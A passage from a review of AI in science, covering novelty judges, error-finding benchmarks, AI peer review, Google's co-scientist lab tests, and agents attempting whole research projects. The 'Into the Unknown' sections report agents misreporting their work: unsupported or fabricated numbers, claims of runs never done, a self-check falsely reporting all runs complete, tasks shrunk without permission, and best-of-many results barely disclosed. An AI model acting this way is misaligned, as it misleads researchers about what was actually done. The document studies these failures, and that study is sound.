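ClaimNov splits a proposal into claims, finds the closest earlier claims and shows the judge the matches. Given only the nearest abstracts, the judge rejected 12% of the later-published ideas. The difference between ClaimNov and CoI-Agent on whole proposals may be due to chance, because many came from the same papers. ClaimNov had a clearer advantage when the team added one old contribution to each of 100 new ideas, keeping 91 of them compared with 76 for CoI-Agent. This matters because most good proposals are partly old. For example, a plan to stop mud from releasing phosphorus can be new even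 though the release itself is well known.

### SPOT's confirmed errors

Benchmarks for finding errors can have firmer right answers than novelty benchmarks, which have to rely on somebody's opinion or the later literature. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers from 2024 onwards with 91 errors that the papers' authors had admitted. The errors include 37 faulty equations or proofs and 27 duplicated images. Thirty-two of the 91 led to a retraction and the others to a correction.

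The model receives the full text and figures and must list every error with its location. A flag counts as correct only if it gives the right place and describes the same problem. Two measures summarise the result:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all known errors

Precision shows how much of a reader's checking time would be well spent, and recall shows how much the model would miss. OpenAI's o3 had the best scores of the ten models, with 6.1% precision and 21.1% recall. That is roughly what a model would score if it raised 311 flags across the 83 papers and 19 were correct:

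precision = 19 / 311 = 6.1%

recall = 19 / 91 = 20.9%

A reader would check about 16 flags for each confirmed error and still miss about 72 errors. These counts are approximate because the published figures are averages over eight runs. Son and colleagues also report that o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single attempt and 37.8% in at least one of four attempts, so it often missed errors in one attempt that it found in another.

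A flag also counts as wrong if it identifies a real error that is not on the list, which could make precision look too low. Experts examined the models' flags on two withdrawn papers to see how often this happened, and found one real unlisted error, a surface area in the wrong units. Mistaken flags were more typical. For example, o3 claimed that a chemistry paper contradicted itself about how much acid to use, but the two figures were the acid's strength before mixing and its strength in the final mixture.

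Newer systems do much better on part of this test. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 29 of SPOT's errors in equations and proofs, all from mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55%) in a single pass. Google's tool, which divides a paper into sections and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 26 (90%).

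These figures are not directly comparable with o3's 21%, which covers every kind of error, including duplicated images, where o3 found none. o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs in at least one of four attempts, under a stricter marking rule. Jayaram and colleagues don't report precision for this test, so it is unclear how many false alarms came with the 26 errors. Their tool can also search the web, where the retractions are public, so it could have found answers there.

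### Planted errors

Admitted errors are scarce, so most newer tests plant errors in sound papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used language models to insert 357 errors into 30 recent papers. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a changed second decimal place in the abstract, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The team ran several models with a one-sentence request for a referee's report and again with 978 lines of instructions. They also tested their own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with tools that check calculations and read cited papers.

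| Reviewer | Instructions | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37% | 51% |
| Skepthical | Built in | 71% | 77% |

A scientist who prompted Gemini with a single sentence would conclude that models can hardly review papers. All three models are several releases old, so current ones may find more errors.

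Misquoted sources were the hardest errors to find in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical, which has to open the cited papers, found 47% of these errors, and no other system found more than 27%. Anthropic's agent Claude Code could also have downloaded the cited papers but never did.

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on clean copies and had other models and tools check the flags. For most systems, fewer than 10% of flags were clearly false. This figure is not directly comparable with SPOT's 6% precision, because SPOT counts a flag as wrong unless it matches a listed error, while Zubeldia and colleagues count it as wrong only if the check rejects it, so doubtful flags are not counted as wrong. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

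Errors of omission are harder still to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering text and others by deleting it. GPT-5.5 found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers reported all their measures, and none of the systems' comments raised the possibility that some had been left out. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments in total, and nobody checked whether those about other problems were correct.

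*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures across eight subjects. The best system found 72% of planted errors, and six models together found 83%. Combining models helps because they miss different errors, but it also adds up their false alarms. No one knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones scientists make.

### AI reviews at conferences and journals

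*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far, at the AI conference AAAI-26. Each of 22,977 submissions received one clearly labelled AI review, which cost less than a dollar per paper. These reviews gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead in spotting technical errors. They also judged the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor points and to contain their own errors. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of novelty and importance, which is consistent with the benchmark results. Only 14% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

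Google offered its tool to authors before they submitted to two other computer-science conferences, STOC and ICML. More than 90% of survey respondents said they would use it again. At ICML, 35% said it had found an error in their theory that took over an hour to fix, compared with 12% at STOC, where papers are more mathematical. However, only 65% at one conference and 56% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. All these surveys were voluntary, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

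Journals are also starting to use AI reviewers. The medical journal *NEJM AI* is trying them out in a fast-track process, and two economics societies have agreed to add Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing tool, to their journals' submission process. In Litvak's test, Refine.ink found 57 of the 100 errors and cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with human reviewers. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, nearly all from *Nature Communications*. They rated 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, compared with 92% of those from the best human reviewer of each paper. But they rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of the best human reviewer's.

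The AI reviewers could raise at most five points per paper, while the humans had no limit. Kim and colleagues call this a stricter standard for AI, but a limit also encourages reviewers to leave out minor points, which raises the share of good ones. The best human reviewers still received more fully positive ratings in total (544, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2), so an author who wanted as much useful criticism as possible would have been better off with them.

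Two AI reviewers also made the same criticism more often than two humans did (21% of the pairs compared, against 3%). About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and most of these were correct. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel is therefore useful, but adding a second or third helps less.

### Models judging their own work

None of these studies asked models to review papers they had written, so the closest evidence comes from the planted errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro inserted the errors in the machine-learning papers and found 51% of them when it reviewed the papers with detailed instructions, fewer than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. It also came last in astrophysics, where a Claude model had inserted the errors, so these results don't clearly show that Gemini was unusually good or bad at finding its own.

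Planting an error is different from making one by mistake, though. A model that writes a false formula because it learned the formula wrongly will probably miss the error when it reviews the paper. Agents that carry out whole research projects often fail to check their own papers. Since different models miss different errors, asking a second model is likely to be a better check than asking the first one again.

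Judges might also favour their own writing. Liu and colleagues warn of this in their study, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and judged the proposals. Any such bias did not stop Sonnet from rejecting, in the strictest check, 96% of the later-published ideas it had written itself. In RQ-Bench, both judges had also written questions, but both gave GPT-5.5's the highest scores, and DeepSeek rated Gemini's questions slightly above its own. The models that forecast machine-learning experiments showed no preference for their own ideas either.

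The RQ-Bench judges all favored questions whose ideas came from a model. Wording alone is unlikely to explain this preference, because Gemini also wrote the final text of the published questions. Switching to a judge from another company would probably not remove the preference.

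## Hypotheses tested in the laboratory: Google's AI co-scientist

Laboratory results, such as whether a drug kills leukaemia cells, do not depend on who proposed the hypothesis, whereas an LLM judge may prefer an idea because a model wrote it. The best-known laboratory tests of machine-made hypotheses involve the AI co-scientist, a group of agents that Google announced in February 2025 and that originally ran on its Gemini 2.0 model. Biologists have tested its proposals on cancer cells and miniature livers, and *Nature* published the main paper in May 2026.

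Several of the proposals worked, but the tests were small, and most had no comparison with drugs picked at random or by a specialist working alone.

### From a research goal to a ranked list

A scientist gives the system a research goal in ordinary language, such as explaining why only some lakes turn green, and can add papers or criticism along the way. Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, describes what the main agents do. The generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, partly by simulating debates. The reflection agent reviews each one for quality, novelty and plausibility. The ranking agent then runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs, and the evolution agent combines or rewrites the leaders. The meta-review agent collects the criticisms and passes them to the other agents.

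In the lake case, the generation agent might propose both the virus and the mud hypotheses. The reflection agent could object that the virus hypothesis does not explain why the next valley's lakes stay clear. The evolution agent might add an oxygen threshold to the mud hypothesis, and the new version would compete against the old one in the tournament. The system improves its hypotheses by writing more candidates, criticising them and keeping the ones that win. Gemini itself does not learn anything during this process.

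### What the Elo rating measures

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. If hypotheses A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, the rating of A becomes

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move.

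Suppose the mud hypothesis has 1,300 points and the virus hypothesis has 1,200. The expected score of the mud hypothesis is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64. With K = 32, a common value in chess, the mud hypothesis gains 32 × (1 − 0.64) = 11.5 points if it wins, and the virus hypothesis loses the same number. If the virus hypothesis wins instead, it gains 20.5 points because the result was less expected, and the ratings become 1,279.5 for the mud and 1,220.5 for the virus.

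Gemini picks the winner of each match in this tournament, whereas in chess the rules determine who has won. It does so after a simulated debate for hypotheses near the top and a quicker comparison for the rest. A high rating therefore means that Gemini tends to pick a hypothesis over its rivals.

Google's researchers checked the tournament's ratings by giving the system questions from the hardest part of GPQA, a multiple-choice test, as research goals. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right for 78.4% of the questions. This is only weak evidence that the tournament can pick out true hypotheses, because a model can often rule out a wrong GPQA answer by reasoning from what is already known.

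The ratings also rose the longer the system worked on a goal. On 15 goals written by specialists, its best hypotheses were eventually rated higher than the specialists' own best guesses. But ratings can rise without the hypotheses getting truer, as Yang and Shi found when they tuned a procedure to raise the scores given by an LLM judge.

Google also had experts compare the co-scientist's output with that of three ordinary models, including OpenAI's o1, on 11 goals. The co-scientist did best on every measure, scoring 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. If the experts had ranked the four outputs at random, each system would have averaged about 2.5, and a given system would have averaged 2.36 or better over 11 goals about four times in ten. The experts' preference is therefore very weak evidence that the extra agents helped.

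### Drugs for leukaemia

The laboratory results are more interesting. The table counts them.

| Case | What the system proposed | What researchers tested | What worked | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia, first set | A ranked list of existing drugs | 5 drugs that specialists chose from the list | 3 | No drugs chosen another way |
| Leukaemia, new candidates | Compounds with no earlier evidence against the disease | 3 compounds | 1 | No compounds chosen another way |
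| Liver fibrosis | 3 types of drug target | All 3 | 2 | 2 targets chosen by a scientist, neither of which worked |
| Spread of DNA between bacteria | 5 explanations | The top one, against a finished experiment | It matched | Other language models, which missed the answer |

Acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) is an aggressive blood cancer. Google's researchers asked the system for drugs that doctors already use for other diseases and that might also treat AML. Specialists chose five of its suggestions, and three of them, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Published evidence already showed that some of the five acted against such cells, so those drugs were fairly likely to work.

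The other set was a harder test, since the system had to find compounds that nobody had linked to AML. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, reports that researchers tested selected candidates on four AML cell lines and one non-cancerous cell line. The one success was KIRA6, an experimental compound, which was most active against the KG-1a line and less active against MOLM-13 and HL-60.

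Tests on non-cancerous cells help to show whether a compound targets leukaemia or is toxic to cells in general. They do not show whether the system chose well, because a different list of drugs might have damaged the leukaemia cells just as much. A success also does not confirm the system's reason for choosing a drug. KIRA6, for example, blocks more than one protein, so it could kill the cells through a different mechanism from the one proposed.

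### Why a hit rate needs a baseline

Three successes out of five is a hit rate of 60%. How impressive that is depends on how many drugs picked at random would also have worked. The table shows what to expect from five random picks, for different shares of active drugs in the collection.

| Share of the collection that works | Expected successes in 5 | Chance of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.1% |
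| 20% | 1 | 6% |
| 40% | 2 | 32% |
| 60% | 3 | 68% |

The system's result would be very hard to explain as luck if one drug in 20 slowed these cells, but unremarkable if two in five did. Which row applies depends on the collection of drugs and on what counts as success. A collection of cancer drugs will contain many that kill cancer cells in a dish, particularly at high doses, while a random selection from a pharmacy would contain far fewer.

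Random selection is also a low baseline, because cancer specialists don't choose drugs at random. If specialists working alone would have had the same 60% success rate, the system has saved them some reading but has not improved their choices. Specialists also picked the five AML drugs from the system's list, so the 60% reflects both the list and their judgement.

A fair test would put the system's choices, a specialist's choices and random choices through the same experiment, without telling the people who run it which are which. It would also need more than a handful of drugs. Suppose the system's choices work 30% of the time and a specialist's 10%. With 20 drugs in each group, the typical result would be six successes against two, which could easily be chance. With 60 in each group, it would be 18 against six, which chance would be much less likely to produce.

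### Targets for liver fibrosis

The liver study is a step towards that design. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) looked for drugs to treat the scar tissue that builds up in damaged livers, in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. Gary Peltz of Stanford University, who led the work, gave the system a single, carefully prepared prompt. It already specified the experimental method and the kind of cause to consider, which was changes in how cells switch genes on and off without altering the DNA.

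The system proposed blocking any of three kinds of protein, known as HDACs, DNMT1 and BRD4. For comparison, Peltz chose two other targets from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4. The team then grew organoids, tiny clusters of human liver cells, and added each drug along with a signalling protein that causes scarring.

Vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks HDACs, and all three drugs that block BRD4 prevented the scarring without poisoning the cells. The DNMT1 drug did not prevent scarring and was toxic. Neither of the drugs for Peltz's targets reduced scarring. The results therefore supported two of the system's three targets and neither of Peltz's two.

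This is better evidence than a hit rate alone, but there is not much of it. Two of the five targets worked, and both were among the three the system chose. Three targets picked at random from the five would include both successes 30% of the time. Counted by drug, four of the system's five worked and neither of the two comparison drugs did. That looks stronger, but three of the four successful drugs block the same protein, so they are not independent.

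Peltz was also only one scientist, choosing targets for a study of the system, and other specialists might have chosen differently. He told Dolan that he picked targets with more published support than the system's. EZH2 drugs had reduced scarring in two mouse studies. Their failure here could mean that the mouse results do not apply to people, or that the organoids lack something that matters in a real liver. The organoids contain no immune cells, for example, which are important in liver disease.

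The vorinostat idea was not entirely new either. Peltz found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, of which seven mentioned the drug and only two tested it directly against fibrosis. I still think the suggestion was useful, because most specialists would never come across those two papers, and an overlooked idea that works helps a patient as much as an original one. But the system may have found the idea in the literature instead of working it out.

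Guan and colleagues also studied the drugs' effects with methods the system suggested. Using one of them, they found that vorinostat prevented 91% of the changes that the scarring signal caused in how the cells' DNA was packed. The team added the drugs at the same time as the signal, so the experiments show that vorinostat can prevent scarring. Most patients would need a drug that reverses it, which Peltz's laboratory has begun to study.

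### How DNA spreads between bacteria

The most famous case is about a question biologists had already answered. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that use phages (viruses that infect bacteria) to move between bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that injects it into a cell. A cf-PICI can make its own heads but not tails.

Identical cf-PICIs turn up in many species of bacteria, which was puzzling because a phage can usually infect only one species or strain. The team found through experiments that cf-PICI heads leave the cell without tails and attach to tails from many different phages, including phages that infect other species, which lets the cf-PICI enter new kinds of bacteria.

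When Google asked the team to try the system, the researchers chose this question because they could check its answer. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* says they had thought about the topic for over ten years. Their result was still unpublished, and Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) attributes the delay to a pending patent. The system is therefore unlikely to have seen the finished answer.

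The system produced five ranked explanations within days. The first was that the heads can interact with a wide range of phage tails, which is the central idea of the team's answer. Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) assessed all five in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* and reported that some opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

The main objection is that the system was given much of the answer. It received a 2023 paper in which the team had shown that cf-PICIs take tails from phages. At the time, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages in the same cell, so the system only had to drop that restriction. It may have done so through reasoning, or it may just have failed to notice the restriction.

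Penadés accepts that the pieces were already public, but says in Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?* that they were scattered across separate publications and the system put them together. He adds that other AI systems did not find the answer, and that some failed even when he gave them the paper that described it.

I find the first half of this reply more convincing than the second. Many human hypotheses arise from combining published pieces, as ResearchBench assumes. But a model that cannot find an answer in a paper that contains it has trouble reading, so its failure is poor evidence that the answer was hard to think of.

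Comparing ten years with a few days is also unfair to the biologists, because they spent much of the ten years on experiments and the system did none. Their earlier work had also established most of the facts needed to ask the question, including that cf-PICIs make heads but no tails.

Even if the match came from real reasoning, it is one success on one question. In the larger test by Chen and colleagues, the best single models, with five tries per paper, matched the main idea of more than half of the papers. Those papers were mostly about other subjects, so the rate may not apply to questions about bacteria. Still, it suggests that such matches are now fairly common, and that one match is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed.

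### Robin, Kosmos and later work

The leukaemia and liver studies tested hypotheses and ended with the results. Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, also uses the results to decide what to try next. In *Robin*, Ghareeb (2026) calls it the first system in biology to combine generating hypotheses and using the results in one continuous workflow, though people still carry out the experiments.

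FutureHouse tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. After the first experiments, it recommended measuring gene activity in cells treated with a compound called Y-27632. The measurements showed that a gene involved in moving fats out of cells had become more active. Robin then suggested two more drugs, ripasudil and KL001.

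According to Clinical Laboratory International (2026), ripasudil raised the cells' uptake of debris to 1.89 times the level in cells that received only the solvent. The solvent is a proper control for testing whether the drug has an effect, but, as with leukaemia, it does not help judge the choice of drug. Ripasudil blocks the same enzymes as Y-27632, so a pharmacologist who had seen the first results might well have tried it next. KL001 is a more original suggestion because it acts through the cells' daily rhythm, and FutureHouse (2025) knew of no earlier proposal to treat the disease that way.

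The drugs that Robin and the co-scientist proposed have not been through the tests that would show whether they help patients with these diseases. Nature Asia (2026) notes that Robin's would need further laboratory studies and clinical trials. Researchers have since moved on to harder questions. Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* (2026) describes how Filippo Menolascina used Co-Scientist, as Google now calls it, to look for new drug combinations and to study why the approved liver drug resmetirom helps only some patients.

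Edison Scientific, a FutureHouse spin-off, released Kosmos in November 2025. Kosmos starts from a data set instead of a disease, and spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading papers before it writes a report. Edison had scientists check 102 statements from these reports, and the scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate. This figure differs from a laboratory hit rate because most of the statements describe an analysis or an earlier paper.

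| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine the two | 57.9% |

The interpretations are the closest to hypotheses, and they were the least reliable. The percentage is 11 out of 19, so the true rate could be well under half or over 70%. Edison also presented seven discoveries made with Kosmos. Three reproduced findings that scientists had already made but that Kosmos had not looked up, much like the bacterial case, and four were new. These seven are selected successes, so calculating a hit rate would also require a count of the failures.

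*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026), a review of such systems, calls the evidence for a full cycle of hypothesis, experiment and revision "still often anecdotal". One reason is that biological tests are expensive. The expense also discourages laboratories from running a proper baseline, because every drug chosen at random uses up an experiment that could have tested a drug somebody thinks is promising.

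## Whole research projects: Into the Unknown

Experiments on cells are slow and expensive, but some research needs only a computer. An agent can attempt all of such a study, from writing the code and running the simulations to writing the paper. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on this in October 2026. Scientists proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers. As far as they knew, nobody had published these studies, and each agent attempted all 15. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition for success, and 114 failed a check on whether they described the work honestly.

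The best agent was GPT-6 Astra, which had a near-perfect score on TheoPhysEval. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page lists it at 68% on 70 workflows from researchers' own work. Unlike the problems in those two tests, the follow-up studies have no known answers.

### From a direction to a rubric

Ten scientists took part, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Their papers cover quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials and machine learning.

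One problem builds on a 2019 paper about letting a computer choose where an X-ray instrument should measure next. The method takes a few measurements, estimates the values in between, works out how uncertain each estimate is, and uses this to pick the next point. Someone studying a lake could use it to decide where to lower an oxygen probe. Two rules for picking the point, SMART and gSMART, already existed. The scientist asked for a new rule that needs fewer measurements than either to reconstruct a set of test functions.

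Scientists described each research direction in two or three sentences, and Claude Opus 5 expanded it into a detailed task description and draft rubrics. The scientists then edited these line by line, making 112 changes. The draft for the measurement problem required an improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The top standard in the final version requires success on four of the five. On each of those, the new rule must match the accuracy that SMART and gSMART reach with the full budget while using no more than half as many measurements, and its error must be at least one standard deviation below theirs for most of the budgets tested. Another edit forbids tuning the rule by hand for each function, and a separate integrity rubric checks that the paper's account of the tuning matches the logs.

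An agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and the task description, which states every condition in the rubrics. It can search the internet and has no time limit. If it stops early, the researchers restart it and have it review its own work, for up to five rounds. At the end it hands in a paper, its code and its logs.

Claude Opus 5 took more than 4,500 steps on the measurement problem. Its new rule met the half-budget standard on one function. On three others it needed 55% to 57% of the measurements to match SMART, and on the fifth it never matched SMART. The agent noticed that changing one setting would have brought those three below 50%, but it didn't change it because that would have meant tuning the rule to the test results.

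Its one clear success was doubtful, though, because on that function SMART, gSMART and the agent's own rule all did worse than picking points at random. The results for SMART and gSMART contradicted the original paper, and the task required the agent to reproduce the old rules' behaviour before trying to beat them. The agent ruled out two explanations, reported that it did not know the cause and finished the paper. The paper failed the integrity check, as did all of Opus 5's papers.

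### Three conditions and two gradings

Lee and colleagues grade each paper on three conditions:

- **Integrity:** the work contains no fabrication and no claims that the records cannot support.
- **Completeness:** the agent delivered everything the task required, such as a plan dated before the final runs.
- **Sufficiency:** the work meets the scientist's conditions for success, such as the standard of four functions out of five.

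An LLM judge goes through the rubric items for each condition and calculates

p = items passed / all items for that condition

Strict grading requires p = 1, and lenient grading requires p ≥ 0.9. A paper counts as valid only if it meets all three conditions under strict grading. The table shows the share of rubric items each agent passed and how many of its 15 papers met each condition.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Other items passed | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% | Completeness, 90% | Sufficiency, 90% |
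|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other agents | 54–65% | 44–67% | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

Under strict grading, one paper was complete (Astra's) and none was sufficient.

Astra passed nearly 98% of its integrity items, yet four of its papers failed. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, a re-analysis of the benchmark, count 2,376 integrity items across the 135 papers, or about 18 per paper. If an agent passes each item with a probability of 0.978, and the items are independent, its chance of passing all 18 is

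0.978¹⁸ = 0.67

That would give about ten clean papers out of 15, close to Astra's actual 11. At Opus 5.5's rate of 90.4%, the chance of a clean paper falls to 0.16, which would give two or three; it had four.

A strict rule makes sense for integrity, because one invented result can ruin a paper. It is harsher for completeness, because many readers would forgive a missing log. The judge found inadequate files or records in 128 of the 135 papers, but these gaps do not explain the whole result. It also found that 83 papers missed the scientific targets, and only 12 met the sufficiency condition even at 90%.

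### What went wrong

Among the 114 papers that failed on integrity, 90 did not match their own code or protocol, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Many had more than one of these faults. Alfaqeeh and colleagues quote typical cases from the judge's notes. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another claimed ten repeats of an experiment that the agent had run nine times. Blatant cheating was rare. Only two papers presented hard-coded numbers as computed results.

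Lee and colleagues examined 64 run records to see how such errors arise. None of the records came from Astra or Opus 5.5. An AI agent labelled the records first, and three of the researchers checked every label. In 58 runs, the agent being tested accepted its own work after inadequate checks. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution. In 21, it made the task smaller without permission.

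Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of formulas at two grid sizes, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that every run had finished, using the list of runs from the same script, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. In another project, GLM-5.3 recorded that it had run all four reference cases while the first, which later failed, was still running.

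GLM-5.3 also shrank a task, an image-processing problem that called for 64 filters. The agent had no deadline, but it estimated that the full set of runs would take 30 hours, so it used 16 filters and fewer, smaller images. It then judged the requirement met because the smaller experiment had worked.

GPT-5.6 Sol developed a new way of describing the surroundings of atoms in a metal. The method missed the target for saving data and did worse than the old one on all three additional metals. After many attempts to improve it, the agent wrote a paper reporting these results. A human researcher might do the same, and the negative result could be useful. Lee and colleagues accept negative findings but object that the agent stopped pursuing a goal the scientist had set.

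More time would probably not have helped much, since longer runs by the same agent were not noticeably better. The median run took 1.3 hours for Astra and 19.5 hours for DeepSeek.

These problems also appear in other benchmarks. Lee and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, a test of machine-learning research in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a subtler problem with agents' behaviour in InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. The agents repeated almost identical training runs, submitted the best result for each data set, and barely disclosed that they had done so.

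### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that contradicts the logs may be a real value taken from the wrong source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers against the agent's files. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, not results, and 158 came from where the paper said they did. The remaining 53 were unsupported results. Of these, 47 appeared in the files only as some other quantity, and six did not appear at all. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the team estimates that about four in five unsupported numbers come from the wrong source.

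One paper, for example, gave 0.045 as the error of its new method, but in the files this was a standard deviation from a different run. Another reported the baseline's score as that of its new method. Better record-keeping, such as having agents insert numbers into the paper directly from the result files, would prevent many of these mistakes.

The true share of invented numbers could be higher than the estimated one in five, because agents save so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere in their files. When the team added 7 to the last decimal place of each number, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually have a match too, and the annotators could have classed it as coming from the wrong source. One paper's figure of 1.57 for the extra operations a quantum circuit needed matched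 only a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. The team found only a few matches as unrelated as this, though, and coincidence is a poor explanation for a score that exactly equals the baseline's.

Finding a number in the files proves little, so the team wrote a program that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the file. For example, it accepts an entropy of 0.8749 bits because a result file lists "half_chain_entropy_bits" as 0.87487. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. The program certifies only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest are also correct, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error.

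Across 99 papers, the program certified an average of 76% of Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 14% of Opus 5.5's. The official judge had rated Opus 5.5 about as highly as Sol on integrity. The judge has only two or three items per paper about tracing numbers, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that it checked Opus 5.5's headline results and missed problems elsewhere. They have not labelled enough of that agent's numbers to confirm this.

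### How far to trust the judge

GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best-performing model, and some LLM judges rate their own output more favorably. Lee and colleagues chose it for its consistency, but consistency doesn't rule out bias. When it graded 52 papers four times each, it gave 87% of them the same overall grade every time, compared with 58% for Opus 5.5.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. Opus passed 12 on integrity, while Astra had passed six. The table shows the average share of integrity items that each judge marked as failed.

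| Papers by agents from | Astra as judge | Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Astra was stricter than Opus with OpenAI's agents, so it was not simply favouring its own company's models. The judges differed most on Anthropic's agents. Either judge might favour its own company's agents, but the gap between the judges varies little enough across companies that the variation could be due to chance. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, which makes their lead more credible. The count of 114 failures is less certain, because a more lenient judge would have reported fewer.

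Scientists each read three anonymous AI follow-ups to their own papers, and Lee and colleagues split their comments into separate points. The judge agreed with all 41 points about whether a paper had achieved the scientist's goal. The scientists also named 133 major weaknesses. The rubrics covered 125 of these, and the judge agreed on 104, or 78% of the total. On scientific quality and impact, it agreed with only 35 of 73 points (48%). One scientist complained that the papers did not tell a story, which is hard to turn into a rubric item.

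This comparison shows that the judge can recognise many of the faults in a bad paper, but not whether it would recognise a good one, because no paper passed. Lee and colleagues did not grade follow-ups by human scientists the same way, and human authors might often fail the strict version too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a 2016 check of psychology papers that found at least one inconsistent statistic in about half of them.

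The benchmark also doesn't test the choice of research question, which Bisht and colleagues say current systems leave to people. But in about half the problems, the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question. One of these is about colour vision, where people perceive a large difference between two colours as less than the sum of the small steps between them. The scientist suggested that this effect might follow the eye's three types of cone cell, and the agent had to test the idea against alternatives. The results are therefore evidence of how well agents test a scientist's hypothesis, but little evidence of whether they could have proposed it.

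### OpenProblemBench

*OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), also from October, gave seven models 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics that need only an argument to solve, and had four models judge each attempt. On average the judges accepted 14.0% of GPT-6 Astra's solutions, and no other model averaged much above 7%. Individual judges accepted between nine and 15 of Astra's solutions, and all four accepted the same eight. The judges disagreed far more about whether solutions claimed more than they proved. One found this fault in 25 of GLM-5.3-Flash's 82 attempts and another in 76, while no judge found it in more than seven of Astra's. No independent experts checked the solutions, so the 14% rests on other models' judgments. Mathematicians could settle most of these cases by reading the arguments, but a reader of Fable's paper would have to compare its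 plan with its logs to discover that four runs never took place.

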